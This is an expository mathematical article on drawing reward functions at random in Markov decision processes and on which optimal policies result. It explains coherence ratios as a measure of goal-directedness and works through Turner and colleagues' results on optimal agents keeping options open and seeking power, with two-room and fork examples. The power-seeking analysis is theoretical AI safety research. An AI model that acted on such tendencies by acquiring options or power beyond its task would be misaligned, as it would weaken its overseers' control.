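# Which policies become likely when a reward function is drawn at random and then optimised

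## Drawing a reward at random and acting optimally on it

In reinforcement learning theory, a reward function assigns a number to each thing that can happen to an agent. The numbers represent a goal, and the agent acts well by that reward function if it collects a high total over time. Usually somebody chooses the reward function and then looks for the best way of acting on it, but one can also draw it at random and then act optimally on the result. The resulting behaviour is also random, though some ways of acting are much more likely than others because they are best for many more reward functions.

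Two lines of work use this procedure. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) use it to study what optimal agents tend to do when nobody knows their reward function. In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) use it to define goal-directedness. They call a policy goal-directed to the extent that the procedure produces it more often than chance would. An environment with two rooms is enough to illustrate the method that both use.

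### States, actions and discounting

A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of a set of states, a set of actions and, for each state and action, the probabilities of each possible next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. Textbooks normally include a reward function in the definition, but we start here with an MDP that lacks one, which Turner and colleagues call a rewardless MDP.

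Take two rooms, A and B. In each room the agent can stay or cross to the other, and both actions always succeed. A policy is a rule that gives the action for every state (a stochastic policy gives action probabilities instead). Two rooms with two actions each allow four deterministic policies:

- Stay put: stay in whichever room the agent is in.
- Settle in A: stay in A, cross from B.
- Settle in B: cross from A, stay in B.
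- Alternate: cross from both.

Ranking these policies requires a way to add up reward over time. The standard method multiplies reward one step later by a discount rate γ, reward two steps later by γ², and so on. A reward of 1 per step then adds up to 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ = 0.9. Raising γ from near 0 to near 1 shifts almost all the weight from the next reward to the long run.

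Suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 in A and 0 in B, and γ = 0.9. Settling in A gives a discounted return of 10 from A and 9 from B, since the first step in B earns no reward. Alternating gives about 5.3 from A and 4.7 from B. Staying put gives 10 from A, the same as settling in A, but 0 from B. An optimal policy has to do at least as well as every other policy from every state, so only "settle in A" is optimal. A reward function on a finite MDP always has at least one optimal deterministic policy, and it may have several.

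An agent that starts in A and follows "stay put" never enters B, so it never reveals that it has the wrong instruction for B. Turner and colleagues therefore describe behaviour by its visit distribution, the discounted count of visits to each state from a given start. From A, "stay put" and "settle in A" have the same visit distribution, with ten discounted visits to A and none to B. If reward depends only on the state, the value of a policy is the count for each state times the reward there, summed over states. The probability of a policy and the probability of the behaviour an observer would see are therefore different quantities, because the first also depends on what the agent would do in rooms it never enters.

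### Why "optimal for some reward" excludes nothing

Every policy is optimal for some reward function, so this property can't distinguish goal-directed policies from others. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* gives the example of a reward that is zero everywhere, which makes all policies equally good and therefore optimal.

Excluding constant rewards does not fix the definition. Take any deterministic policy and give a reward of 1 whenever the agent does what the policy prescribes, and 0 otherwise. The policy then earns 1, the maximum, at every step. Any other policy differs from it in at least one state, and an agent that starts there earns less. In the two rooms, for example, a reward for staying makes the aimless-looking policy "stay put" the only optimal one. Skalse and colleagues prove in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) that for any rewardless MDP and any policy,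 some reward function makes that policy optimal. If the policy is deterministic, their construction makes it the only optimal one. If it is stochastic, the same construction also makes optimal every other policy that takes only actions the original policy might take.

This difficulty has long been known in inverse reinforcement learning, the problem of working out a reward function from observed behaviour. According to Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Russell observed in 1998 that the problem is ill-posed, since even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not determine the reward. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell used the term degeneracy for the fact that the observed policy is optimal under a large set of reward functions. They proposed heuristics for choosing a reward from this set that distinguishes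 the observed policy as clearly as possible from other policies. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that no single experiment can rule out constant rewards.

The problem persists in later work, though the terminology is clearer. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) uses the term "feasible set" for all the rewards compatible with an expert's behaviour. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) still needs constraints to exclude degenerate rewards, because a solver may otherwise return one, depending on its objective or tie-breaking rule.

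Inverse reinforcement learning selects one reward from a policy's feasible set. A definition of goal-directedness can instead measure the size of the set. Every policy has a feasible set, but some are large and others are very small. Measuring this size requires a probability distribution over reward functions, called the reward prior, because without some weighting of rewards nothing distinguishes "stay put" from "settle in A".

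### The distribution over policies

Xu and Rivera use the simplest prior over reward functions. They fix a deterministic MDP and draw a reward for each transition (a combination of state, action and next state). The rewards are independent and identically distributed (IID), uniform between −1 and 1. They then choose a policy uniformly at random from those that are optimal for the resulting reward function. This procedure is called uniform reward sampling (URS).

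One draw in the two rooms might give 0.2 for staying in A, 0.8 for crossing from A to B, 0.5 for crossing back and −0.4 for staying in B. With γ = 0.9 the agent does best by going back and forth, so this draw produces "alternate". Another draw produces something else. Write N(R) for the number of policies that are optimal for the reward function R. The probability of a policy π under URS is then

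P(π | URS) = the average over R of: 1/N(R) if π is optimal for R, and 0 if it is not.

For each reward function, probability is split equally among the optimal policies, so the probabilities add up to 1. With independent continuous rewards on transitions, exact ties have probability zero, so N(R) is almost always 1 and P(π | URS) is the prior probability of π's feasible set.

URS draws the reward function first, then chooses a policy that is optimal for it. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proves that an agent that must choose its policy while still uncertain about its reward, with no chance to learn more, should optimise the mean of the reward function. Under URS every transition has mean reward zero, so such an agent would have no reason to prefer any policy to any other.

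The probabilities for the two rooms can be worked out by hand. (The two-room figures are original calculations and come from none of the works named.) "Alternate" shows the method. Shift and rescale the rewards to lie between 0 and 1, which changes no ranking in this environment, and let x be the reward for crossing out of A and y the reward for crossing out of B. Alternating is optimal exactly when staying in A pays no more than (x + γy)/(1 + γ) and staying in B pays no more than (y + γx)/(1 + γ). A uniform draw between 0 and 1 falls below a threshold with probability equal to the threshold, so the answer is the average of the product of the two thresholds:

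P(alternate | URS) = [(1 + γ²)/4 + 2γ/3] / (1 + γ)².

A longer integral of the same kind gives

P(stay put | URS) = (1 − γ)(3 + 4γ) / (12(1 + γ)),

and by symmetry the two settling policies share what is left. The last column of the table uses a different prior, with one independent uniform reward for each room and none for the act of staying or crossing.

| Policy | γ = 0 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.9 | γ → 1 | Rewards on rooms, 0 < γ < 1 |
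|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay put | 0.250 | 0.139 | 0.029 | 0 | 0 |
| Settle in A | 0.250 | 0.287 | 0.340 | 0.354 | 0.500 |
| Settle in B | 0.250 | 0.287 | 0.340 | 0.354 | 0.500 |
| Alternate | 0.250 | 0.287 | 0.292 | 0.292 | 0 |

At γ = 0 the agent compares only the immediate rewards of its two actions. Each action is equally likely to win in each room, so drawing a reward function at random and optimising it gives the same distribution over policies as tossing a fair coin for each room. As γ rises, "stay put" becomes less likely. It is optimal only if neither room is better than the other by enough to justify moving, and a patient agent will move for a very small difference.

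### Comparing with a policy chosen blindly

A probability of 0.340 is hard to interpret without knowing how many policies there are. The natural baseline is uniform policy sampling (UPS), which draws the action in each state uniformly at random and uses no reward. Under UPS, each of the |Π| deterministic policies has probability 1/|Π|. Xu and Rivera observe that URS reduces to UPS when the reward is zero everywhere, which is the trivial reward that caused the problem with the first definition. Every policy is then optimal, and the tie rule spreads the probability evenly among them.

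The coherence ratio of a policy π is

C(π) = P(π | URS) / P(π | UPS) = |Π| × P(π | URS).

In the two rooms at γ = 0.9, each settling policy has a ratio of about 1.36, "alternate" about 1.17 and "stay put" about 0.12. A ratio of 1 means that the policy is as common among optimal policies as among random ones. The average of C over policies drawn by UPS is always 1, so if some policies have ratios above 1, others must have ratios below 1. Xu and Rivera let the ratio range from zero to infinity, but in any finite environment it cannot exceed |Π|, because no probability under URS exceeds 1. In the two rooms, the ratio therefore cannot exceed 4 under any prior.

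The ratio can be estimated directly only in tiny environments. Ten states with four actions each already allow 4¹⁰ policies, over a million, and nearly all of them would not be optimal for any reward function in a sample of ten thousand. Small changes in the reward can also remove many policies from the optimal set at once. Xu and Rivera note that if two routes to the same rewarding place are exactly tied, the slightest extra reward on one of them rules out half of the optimal policies.

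Their way round this is to turn the question about. Toss a fair coin. On heads draw a policy by URS, on tails by UPS, and then show somebody the policy and ask which way the coin fell. Let p be the probability that the policy came from URS, given the policy. Bayes' theorem gives

p = ½ P(π | URS) / [½ P(π | URS) + ½ P(π | UPS)].

The halves cancel, leaving

p = P(π | URS) / [P(π | URS) + P(π | UPS)], and 1 − p = P(π | UPS) / [P(π | URS) + P(π | UPS)].

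Divide the first by the second and the denominators drop out:

p/(1 − p) = P(π | URS) / P(π | UPS) = C(π).

"Settle in A" at γ = 0.9 has p = 0.340/(0.340 + 0.250), or about 0.576, so p/(1 − p) is 0.576/0.424, which is 1.36 again. A classifier trained on labelled policies from both sources can estimate p from features of the policy, even for policies that never occurred in the sample. The estimate's accuracy depends on whether the features capture what matters, which is an open question in the ten-state experiments where Xu and Rivera test this method.

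The number p assumes a population in which half the policies are optimal for a random reward and half are chosen by coin toss. Interpreting it as the probability that some system has a goal would require knowing how common goal-pursuing systems were to begin with. If only one policy in a hundred came from URS, the odds that "settle in A" came from URS would be the strength of the evidence, 1.36, times the starting odds, 1/99, or about 1 to 73.

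### Choices that change the answer

The procedure does not require uniform rewards on transitions, and the table already shows how much the results depend on that choice. Turner and colleagues put rewards on states, and for illustration often take them to be independent and uniform between 0 and 1. In the two-room example, "alternate" is then optimal only if the two rooms have exactly equal rewards, because a discounted average of the two can never exceed the larger. Turner and colleagues make the same point about a pair of states in their own example and call such behaviour dominated. With rewards on transitions, the agent can be rewarded for the crossing itself, so alternating can be optimal without a tie.

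The sign of the rewards makes no difference in the two rooms, because adding a constant to every reward raises the value of every policy equally. This no longer holds if part of the environment has a fixed reward of zero, such as a state after which nothing more happens. Positive rewards then favour continuing, and negative ones favour stopping. Sparse priors, which give most transitions no reward, are one alternative to URS and have the same issue. Orseau and colleagues go further in *Agents and Devices* (2018) and put a general prior over goals.

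URS also needs a rule for ties between optimal policies, and that rule interacts with the baseline. Suppose room A has two buttons that both mean "stay", and rewards depend only on the room. There are now six policies, each with probability 1/6 under UPS. When A is the better room, two policies tie for best, and URS gives each a probability of 1/4. When B is better, the one optimal policy has probability 1/2. The coherence ratio was 2 for settling in either room before the extra button was added, and it is now 1.5 for A and 3 for B. The button doesn't change which rooms an agent can reach, but it makes a random policy more likely to stay in A, so settling there is less remarkable.

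Turner and colleagues define an action's optimality probability as the probability, over the reward prior, that at least one optimal policy takes it. Tied actions are therefore each counted in full instead of splitting the probability. In A, each "stay" button would have optimality probability 1/2, and so would crossing, for a total of 1.5. These numbers are fine for comparing actions, but they do not form a distribution from which one could draw a policy.

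Other measures of goal-directedness use the same random baseline but compare something else. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) scores an agent's return on a scale where 0 is the return from uniformly random actions and 1 is the return from full use of the agent's capabilities. This score requires a known task, whereas the coherence ratio requires only a prior over tasks. That makes the ratio attractive, but its assumptions all go into the prior. For practical use, Xu and Rivera draw near-optimal policies instead of the optimal ones in the strict definition, because real agents are hardly ever exactly optimal for anything.

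Once the prior, the discount rate, the tie rule and the baseline are fixed, we can ask four questions about the likely policies. The first is whether they would still be deterministic if stochastic policies were allowed, since the definitions above allow only deterministic ones. The second is whether they keep options open, preferring at a fork the side that leads to more places. The third is whether they seek power, in Turner and colleagues' sense of moving to states from which an agent can do well on average across reward functions. The fourth is whether they head for absorbing states, which no action leaves. The two-room example can't be used to answer the fourth question because neither room is absorbing. Each is what Turner and colleagues call a 1-cycle, a state where some action lets the agent stay, but the agent can always leave through the door.

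## One decision with several actions: why the sampled policy is deterministic

Suppose there is only one state, with n actions that all lead back to it. The reward xᵢ for each action i is drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, such as the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. A stochastic policy that takes action i with probability pᵢ earns p₁x₁ + … + pₙxₙ per step on average. This weighted average cannot exceed the largest reward, and it equals the largest reward only if the policy never takes an action with a smaller one.

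With rewards of 0.3, 0.7 and 0.5, for example, always taking the second action earns 0.7 per step, while an even mix of the second and third earns 0.6. Mixing can be optimal only if two actions tie for the highest reward, and independent continuous rewards tie with probability zero. URS therefore gives probability zero to the whole set of randomising policies, even if the definition allows them. This is stronger than saying that each randomising policy has probability zero, because every single point has probability zero under any continuous distribution.

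Each of the n deterministic policies has probability 1/n, since no action differs from the others before the draw. UPS gives the same 1/n, so every coherence ratio is 1. The discount rate makes no difference, because it multiplies every policy's return by the same 1/(1 − γ). (The worked figures here and below are original calculations unless a source is named.)

The equal shares and the determinism come from different assumptions. If the first of two actions has a reward drawn uniformly between 0 and 2 and the second a reward drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the first is optimal with probability 3/4, but the optimal policy is still deterministic. The policy is also deterministic when the rewards are correlated, provided their joint distribution is continuous. The argument would fail if two rewards were always equal.

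With two actions, every reward function is a point in a square, with the first action's reward on the horizontal axis and the second's on the vertical. The first action is best below the diagonal, the second is best above it, and the two tie on the diagonal. Policies that randomise between the actions are optimal only on the diagonal, which has no area.

### Policies as points in a polytope

In an MDP with several states, an action also affects which rewards the agent can collect later. The return is still linear, however, in the discounted number of times that the agent takes each action in each state. Call this count x(s, a). Let the agent start in state s with probability μ(s), and let all these probabilities be positive, so that a policy with the best average return from this start is also best from every single state. The counts that some stochastic policy can produce are exactly the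 non-negative numbers that satisfy, for every state s′,

Σₐ x(s′, a) = μ(s′) + γ Σₛ,ₐ T(s′ | s, a) x(s, a),

where T(s′ | s, a) is the probability of moving from s to s′ under action a. The left side is the number of discounted visits to s′. The right side adds the chance of starting there to the discounted number of arrivals from elsewhere. The policy can be read back from the counts, since it takes action a in state s with a probability equal to a's share of the visits to s.

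Linear equations and non-negativity conditions like these define a polytope, the many-dimensional version of a polygon. Its corners are the deterministic policies, by a standard linear programming argument. There is one equation per state, and a corner has at most as many non-zero counts as there are equations. Every state receives some visits, so each has at least one non-zero count. At a corner, each state therefore has exactly one, so the policy takes only one action in that state.

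If we draw the polytope as a polygon and the reward function as an arrow, returns rise in the arrow's direction and are equal along any line at right angles to it. The optimal policy is therefore the point of the polygon farthest in the arrow's direction. This point is a corner unless a whole edge at right angles to the arrow is farthest, in which case every mixture of that edge's two corners is optimal.

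The arrows that select a corner fill a wedge bounded by the perpendiculars to the corner's two edges. In more dimensions the wedge becomes a cone, and the probability of a deterministic policy is the share of the reward prior that falls in its cone. If the prior is the same in every direction, as with independent normally distributed rewards of mean zero and equal variance, a corner with interior angle α has probability (180° − α)/360°. A triangle with angles of 90°, 45° and 45° gives its corners probabilities of 1/4, 3/8 and 3/8. Sharper corners are more likely to be selected, so the shape of the environment can make policies unequally likely even under such a prior.

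Turner and colleagues consider only deterministic policies, which is enough in an ordinary MDP because it always has a deterministic optimal policy. They prove that ties are negligible when rewards are assigned to states. Two different visit distributions f and f′ have equal returns under the reward vector r only if (f − f′) · r = 0. The reward vectors that satisfy this equation form a hyperplane, which has one dimension fewer than the space of reward functions and therefore no volume, so a continuous prior gives it probability zero. A finite MDP has finitely many pairs of deterministic policies, so all these ties together also have probability zero.

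### Visit distributions that never win

When rewards are assigned to states, some deterministic policies are no longer corners. In the two-room example with γ = 0.9 and an agent that starts in A, staying in A gives (10, 0) discounted visits to A and B, moving to B and staying there gives (1, 9), and alternating gives about (5.26, 4.74). Each pair adds up to 10, so the three points lie on a line, and the point for alternating lies between the other two. Whatever the rooms' rewards, the return from alternating is about 47% of the return from staying in A plus 53% of the return from moving to B, so alternating can never beat both.

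Turner and colleagues call a visit distribution non-dominated if some reward function and some discount rate make it strictly better than every other one available from the same state. The word "strictly" excludes policies that are optimal only through ties. Turner and colleagues contrast this with Regan and Boutilier's earlier definition, which required only that a visit distribution be optimal for some reward function in a given set. Under that definition, nothing would be dominated if the set included constant rewards.

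Whether a behaviour is dominated depends on the alternatives. If the agent could no longer stay in B, alternating would be the only way to collect B's reward more than once, so it would be the best behaviour from A whenever B had the higher reward. This happens half the time under IID continuous rewards. Alternating can also be optimal when rewards are assigned to transitions, as the table for the two rooms showed. Geometrically, the polytope that counts only states is a projection of the larger polytope that also counts actions, and a corner of the larger polytope can fall in the interior of the projection.

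Every non-dominated visit distribution has a positive probability of being optimal if the prior is broad enough. Turner and colleagues prove this for any prior whose support contains a cube, meaning that all states' rewards can vary independently over some common interval. Their proof takes a reward function that makes the visit distribution strictly best, then shrinks and shifts it to fit inside the cube, which doesn't change which behaviour is best. Because the visit distribution is strictly best, it stays best when the rewards change slightly, and these nearby reward functions together have positive probability. Under such priors, which behaviours can be optimal depends only on the environment, though the prior still affects how often each one is.

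### Ties and how to break them

Policies with the same visit distribution tie even when state rewards are drawn from a continuous distribution. In the earlier example, room A has two buttons that both mean "stay". Turner and colleagues call such actions equivalent because they have the same transition probabilities, so they always tie under state rewards. If we allow stochastic policies and draw uniformly from all the optimal ones, the agent will almost surely randomise between the two buttons whenever A is the better room. Half of all reward draws then produce a stochastic policy, although an observer who records only the rooms would see no randomness.

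Discrete rewards create ties even between actions with different consequences. Let each of two actions have a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability. They tie half the time, and the result depends heavily on what happens then:

| Rule for ties | Always first action | Always second action | Some mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform among deterministic optimal policies | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| First action on the list | 3/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
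| Uniform among all optimal policies, stochastic ones included | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

The second rule makes the first action three times as likely to be chosen as the second, only because it is listed first. With n actions, the probability that there is a single best action is n/2ⁿ, which is below 1% for ten actions. Ties are rarer on finer reward scales, since two actions with k equally likely reward levels tie with probability 1/k. Sparse priors make ties common again, however fine the scale, because they set many rewards to exactly zero.

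### Choosing the best action only most of the time

The result also requires exact optimisation. Softmax, a common softened rule, takes action i with probability proportional to exp(xᵢ/τ), and a lower temperature τ makes it favour high rewards more strongly. With rewards of 0.8 and 0.3, it takes the better action 99.3% of the time at τ = 0.1 and 73% of the time at τ = 0.5. At any positive temperature, every reward function produces a stochastic policy. If the two rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the better action gets at least 99% of the probability in 29% of draws at τ = 0.1 and in 91% at τ = 0.01. The distribution over policies therefore concentrates near the deterministic policies as τ falls.

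The ε-greedy rule takes the best action with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks uniformly at random from all the actions. With four actions and ε = 0.1, the best action gets probability 0.925 and the others get 0.025 each. A random reward function still leads to one of only four policies, but each now lies slightly inside the polytope.

Randomisation can also arise from inference rather than deliberate noise. *Incoherence in goal-conditioned autoregressive models* (2025) describes control as inference, which builds a generative model of actions and derives the policy by conditioning that model on the goal. In a single decision with a uniform prior over actions, the policy is softmax if the chance that action i reaches the goal is proportional to exp(xᵢ/τ).

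Xu, Ngo and Soto (2024), in *Measuring Coherence of Policies in Toy Environments*, propose another way to include imperfect agents. They draw a percentage m, biased towards high values, and then a policy whose expected reward is m% of the optimum. They suggest stopping the optimisation early as one way to get such a policy. In a single decision between two actions with rewards of 1 and 0.4, no deterministic policy earns exactly 90% of the optimum, but a policy that takes the better action five times in six does. Their proposal therefore requires either stochastic policies or some tolerance around the target.

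Softening the choice need not remove the other tendencies of optimal policies. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) extends the power-seeking theorems to a wide range of non-optimal decision procedures. Softmax does, however, remove determinism at any positive temperature.

### An agent that cannot tell two states apart

Everything so far assumes that the agent knows which state it is in. *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, 1994) gives an example in which it does not. There are two actions, and two states that look identical to the agent. One action always leads to the first state and the other to the second. The agent receives a reward of R when it changes state and −R when it stays in the same one. It has no memory, so its policy is a single pair of action probabilities that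 it uses in both states.

If the agent always takes the same action, it earns R at most once and −R on every other step. Choosing actions by tossing a fair coin earns zero per step on average. For R = 1 and γ = 0.9, the best deterministic policy returns −8 from its more favourable starting state, while the coin policy returns 0 on average. From that starting state, the coin policy's advantage is R(2γ − 1)/(1 − γ). When γ is above 1/2, this advantage is positive and grows without limit as R increases. If both starting states are equally likely, the coin policy is better for every positive γ.

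Tossing a coin earns less than the agent could earn with more information. An agent that saw its state would earn 10, and one that remembered its last action would alternate between the two actions and earn at least 8, as Singh and colleagues also note. The polytope argument fails here because the agent must use the same probabilities in both states. The policies it can follow trace a curve through the polytope that never reaches the corner where the agent always changes state, and a point in the middle of this curve can be better than both ends.

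Random rewards produce this situation quite often. Take the same two actions and draw four IID uniform rewards, sA and sB for staying in each state and cA and cB for leaving it. If p is the probability of the action that leads to B, the agent spends a fraction p of its time in B in the long run, and its average reward per step is

(1 − p)² sA + p(1 − p)(cA + cB) + p² sB.

This quadratic has its maximum strictly between p = 0 and p = 1 exactly when the average of cA and cB exceeds both sA and sB. A patient agent that could see its state would alternate under the same condition. For an agent that can't see its state and has no memory, URS therefore puts 7/24 (about 0.292) of its mass on policies that randomise, the same probability as in the γ → 1 column for the two rooms.

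Extending URS to such environments raises two further difficulties. Singh and colleagues show that there may be no memoryless policy that is best for every observation, so "optimal" is undefined until we specify where the agent starts. The long-run average above avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the start. Finding the best memoryless policy is also NP-hard, a result that *Learning Policies with External Memory* attributes to Littman. URS would have to solve that problem for every reward function it drew.

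### Why determinism does not raise the coherence ratio

In a fully observed MDP with continuous rewards on transitions, URS produces a deterministic policy with probability one. UPS, as Xu, Ngo and Soto define it, also draws only deterministic policies, so a policy's being deterministic is not evidence of a goal. In the coin-toss version of the test, someone who learns only that the policy is deterministic should still say that the two sources are equally likely.

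A baseline with stochastic policies would change this, possibly too much. If the baseline drew the action probabilities in each state uniformly from all possible values, it would produce deterministic policies with probability zero, and every policy with positive probability under URS would have an infinite ratio. A classifier could then separate the two sources perfectly by checking for randomness, without learning anything about what the policy does. If the baseline instead drew a deterministic policy half the time, the ratio of every deterministic policy would double. "Settle in A" would rise from 1.36 to 2.72 and "stay put" from 0.12 to 0.23, leaving their order unchanged.

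How much determinism counts as evidence of goals therefore depends on how common it is among systems without goals. A lookup table filled in at random is deterministic, for example. The agent that tosses a coin because it can't see which room it is in is doing the best it can for its reward. With either of these stochastic baselines, its coherence ratio would be zero if the URS probability were still calculated assuming full observation.

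## A fork with one ending on one side and three on the other: keeping options open

In the two rooms the agent could always go back through the door, so no choice permanently removed an option. To find out whether optimal policies keep options open, we need a choice that the agent cannot undo. Suppose going left from the start leads to an absorbing state L, and going right leads to a hub with three one-way exits, to the absorbing states A, B and C. The agent spends one step in the hub and then has to leave. Turner's post *MDPs are not subjective* has a similar graph, also with one ending on one side and three on the other, and states that most reward functions make the side with three optimal when γ is near 1.

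Draw an IID uniform reward between 0 and 1 for each state. An agent that goes left collects R(L) on every later step. An agent that goes right collects R(hub) once and then the best of the three endings' rewards on every step after that. If we multiply both returns by (1 − γ)/γ, the comparison becomes simple. Left is optimal when

R(L) ≥ (1 − γ) R(hub) + γ max(R(A), R(B), R(C)).

The right-hand side is a threshold between 0 and 1, and a uniform draw exceeds a threshold t with probability 1 − t. We therefore need only the average threshold. The hub's reward averages 1/2 and the largest of three uniform draws averages 3/4, so

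P(left) = 1 − [(1 − γ)/2 + 3γ/4] = 1/2 − γ/4.

This is 0.5 at γ = 0, 0.275 at γ = 0.9 and 0.25 in the limit as γ approaches 1. (The figures for this fork and its variants are original calculations.)

A policy also has to give an action for the hub, even if the agent never goes there. With two actions at the start and three at the hub, there are six deterministic policies. Which of A, B and C is best does not depend on how good the best one is, so the probability of each start action is split equally among the three hub actions.

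| At the start | At the hub | UPS | URS, γ → 0 | URS, γ = 0.9 | URS, γ → 1 | Coherence ratio, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | A | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.092 | 0.083 | 0.55 |
| Left | B | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.092 | 0.083 | 0.55 |
| Left | C | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.092 | 0.083 | 0.55 |
| Right | A | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.242 | 0.250 | 1.45 |
| Right | B | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.242 | 0.250 | 1.45 |
| Right | C | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.242 | 0.250 | 1.45 |

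Somebody who watches the agent from the start can't tell the three left policies apart, so there are only four visible behaviours. At γ = 0.9 the agent ends in L with probability 0.275 and in each of A, B and C with probability 0.242. L is the most likely single ending because the agent gets there a step sooner. The agent is more likely to go right than left only because three endings lie that way.

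"Keeping options open" is therefore a slightly misleading name. The agent knows from the start which ending its reward function favours, so when it goes right, it gains nothing from the two endings it doesn't use. An agent that learned its reward function only after the first move would have a reason to want options. It would always go right, because it would expect 3/4 per step from the best of the three endings there and 1/2 from L. POWER measures averages of this kind. URS agents go right at most three times in four, and each one that does so is heading for one particular ending.

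### More endings

With n endings on the right, the best of them averages n/(n + 1), and the same calculation gives

P(left) = 1/2 − γ(n − 1) / (2(n + 1)).

| Endings on the right | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.9 | γ → 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.417 | 0.350 | 0.333 |
| 3 | 0.375 | 0.275 | 0.250 |
| 10 | 0.295 | 0.132 | 0.091 |
| 100 | 0.255 | 0.059 | 0.010 |
| Unlimited | 0.250 | 0.050 | 0 |

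For a patient agent, P(left) tends to 1/(n + 1), since L is one of n + 1 endings that are equally likely to be the best. For a less patient agent, P(left) never falls below (1 − γ)/2, however many endings we add on the right. With enough endings, the best one is worth almost 1 per step, but the agent must first spend a step in the hub, which has weight 1 − γ. In his thesis, Turner proves lower bounds on the strength of such tendencies and finds that the tendencies grow as more power is at stake. In the fork, the tendency to go right grows quickly over the first few added endings and slowly afterwards.

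The coherence ratio is less impressive, because a random policy goes right half the time whatever n is. The ratio of a right policy is therefore 2(1 − P(left)), which cannot exceed 1 + γ. At γ = 0.9, a hundred endings give 1.88 and a million give about 1.9. Seeing an agent go left is more informative. With a hundred endings, the ratio of a left policy is 0.12, so seeing the agent go left divides the odds that its policy came from URS by about 8.5, while seeing it go right less than doubles them.

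### What an agent without foresight does

At γ = 0, every policy in the table is equally likely. This holds in every deterministic environment if rewards belong to transitions, as they do in *Measuring Coherence of Policies in Toy Environments*, and if different actions always have different transitions. Each state is then a separate decision in which every action is equally likely to be optimal. No two states share a transition, so the optimal action in one state is independent of the optimal action in another, and URS gives every policy the same probability as UPS.

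Turner and colleagues point out that when state rewards are IID, an agent with γ = 0, which they treat as the limit of small γ, is equally likely to prefer either next state. This applies to each choice separately, but choices in different states can be linked if they lead to the same place. In the two rooms with rewards on rooms, for example, even a very short-sighted agent settles in the better room, so URS still differs from UPS. In the fork, no two choices share a destination, so URS and UPS agree as γ falls to 0.

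Foresight therefore creates the whole preference for the right-hand side of the fork, but only because that side has more endings. With one ending on each side, P(left) is 1/2 at every discount rate, because looking further ahead makes a patient agent no more likely to prefer one side than the other.

### Swapping rewards between states

Uniform rewards made the calculation easy, but we can show with a short argument that a patient agent's preference doesn't depend on the rewards being uniform.

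The hub's reward has no weight in the limit, so we can ignore it. If L is the best ending under some reward function, swapping the rewards of L and A makes A the best ending, so right becomes optimal. The swap pairs every reward function that makes left optimal with a different one that makes right optimal, and no two reward functions get the same partner. Under an IID prior both members of a pair are equally likely, because the prior doesn't depend on which state has which reward. Left therefore cannot be more likely than right, and it is strictly less likely because when B is the best ending, the agent goes right both before and after the swap.

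The argument fails at γ = 0.9, because the hub's reward then affects the value of going right. If the rewards are 0.8 for L, 0.75 for A, 0 for the hub and less than 0.75 for B and C, left is optimal, since 0.8 exceeds 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675. Swapping the rewards of L and A makes left worth 0.75 and right worth 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so left is still optimal. The left side has no counterpart to the hub, so we cannot exchange the hub's low reward for another.

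This gap matters for some IID priors. Suppose every reward is a penalty of the form −10ᵏ, with k drawn uniformly between 0 and 1,000. Two such penalties almost always differ by a factor of more than a hundred, so only the largest one counts in a comparison. An agent that goes right has to pay the hub's penalty once and the smallest of the three endings' penalties from then on. Right is better only if L's penalty is larger than both. It is larger than the hub's half the time. From this half we must subtract the cases in which A, B and C are all worse than L. In those cases the hub has the smallest of the five penalties and L the second smallest, which happens with probability 1/5 × 1/4 = 1/20. Right is therefore optimal with probability 0.45 and left with probability 0.55, even though three of the four endings are on the right. (The limit of 1/4 for left still holds, but γ would have to be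 absurdly close to 1 to get near it.)

The preference for the right returns if both sides take equally long. Put a corridor W between the start and L, so that the agent spends one step in W just as it would spend one in the hub. Left is now strictly better when

(1 − γ) R(W) + γ R(L) > (1 − γ) R(hub) + γ max(R(A), R(B), R(C)).

Suppose we swap the rewards of W and the hub, and also those of L and A. The left side of the fork is now worth what going to A was worth before, and the right side is worth at least what the left side was worth before. The best ending on the right was at least as good as A, so the inequality reverses and right is strictly better. This argument holds for every discount rate and every IID prior, including the one with enormous penalties.

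The corridor also makes the discount rate less important. With uniform rewards, adding it lowers P(left) from 0.375 to 0.325 at γ = 0.5, and from 0.275 to 0.251 at γ = 0.9. With the corridor, P(left) equals 1/4 + c²/8 − c³/20 for γ of at least 1/2, where c = (1 − γ)/γ. Most of left's excess over 1/4 at γ = 0.9 without the corridor therefore came from reaching its ending sooner.

### Proposition 6.9 and its conditions

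Turner and colleagues turn the swap into a general theorem, their Proposition 6.9. It compares the visit distributions available after two actions, a and a′, in a state s. The distributions for a contain a copy of those for a′ if we can swap some pairs of states, leaving all other states alone, so that every distribution available after a′ becomes one available after a. In the fork with the corridor, we swap W with the hub and L with A.

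The proposition's second condition for comparing optimality probabilities is that, from s, the agent can reach the states beyond a or a′ only by taking one of these two actions, or an equivalent one, in s. If both conditions hold, a tends to be optimal at least as often as a′, at every discount rate from 0 to 1. The proposition makes a parallel claim about POWER, which requires that the agent be unable to return to s after a′.

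The orbit of a reward prior contains every version of the prior that results from permuting the states. "Tends to" means that, in the orbit of any reward prior, at least as many versions make a more likely to be optimal than a′ as make a′ more likely. If a also offers a non-dominated visit distribution outside the copy, then the reverse claim, that a′ tends to be optimal at least as often as a, is false for every γ strictly between 0 and 1.

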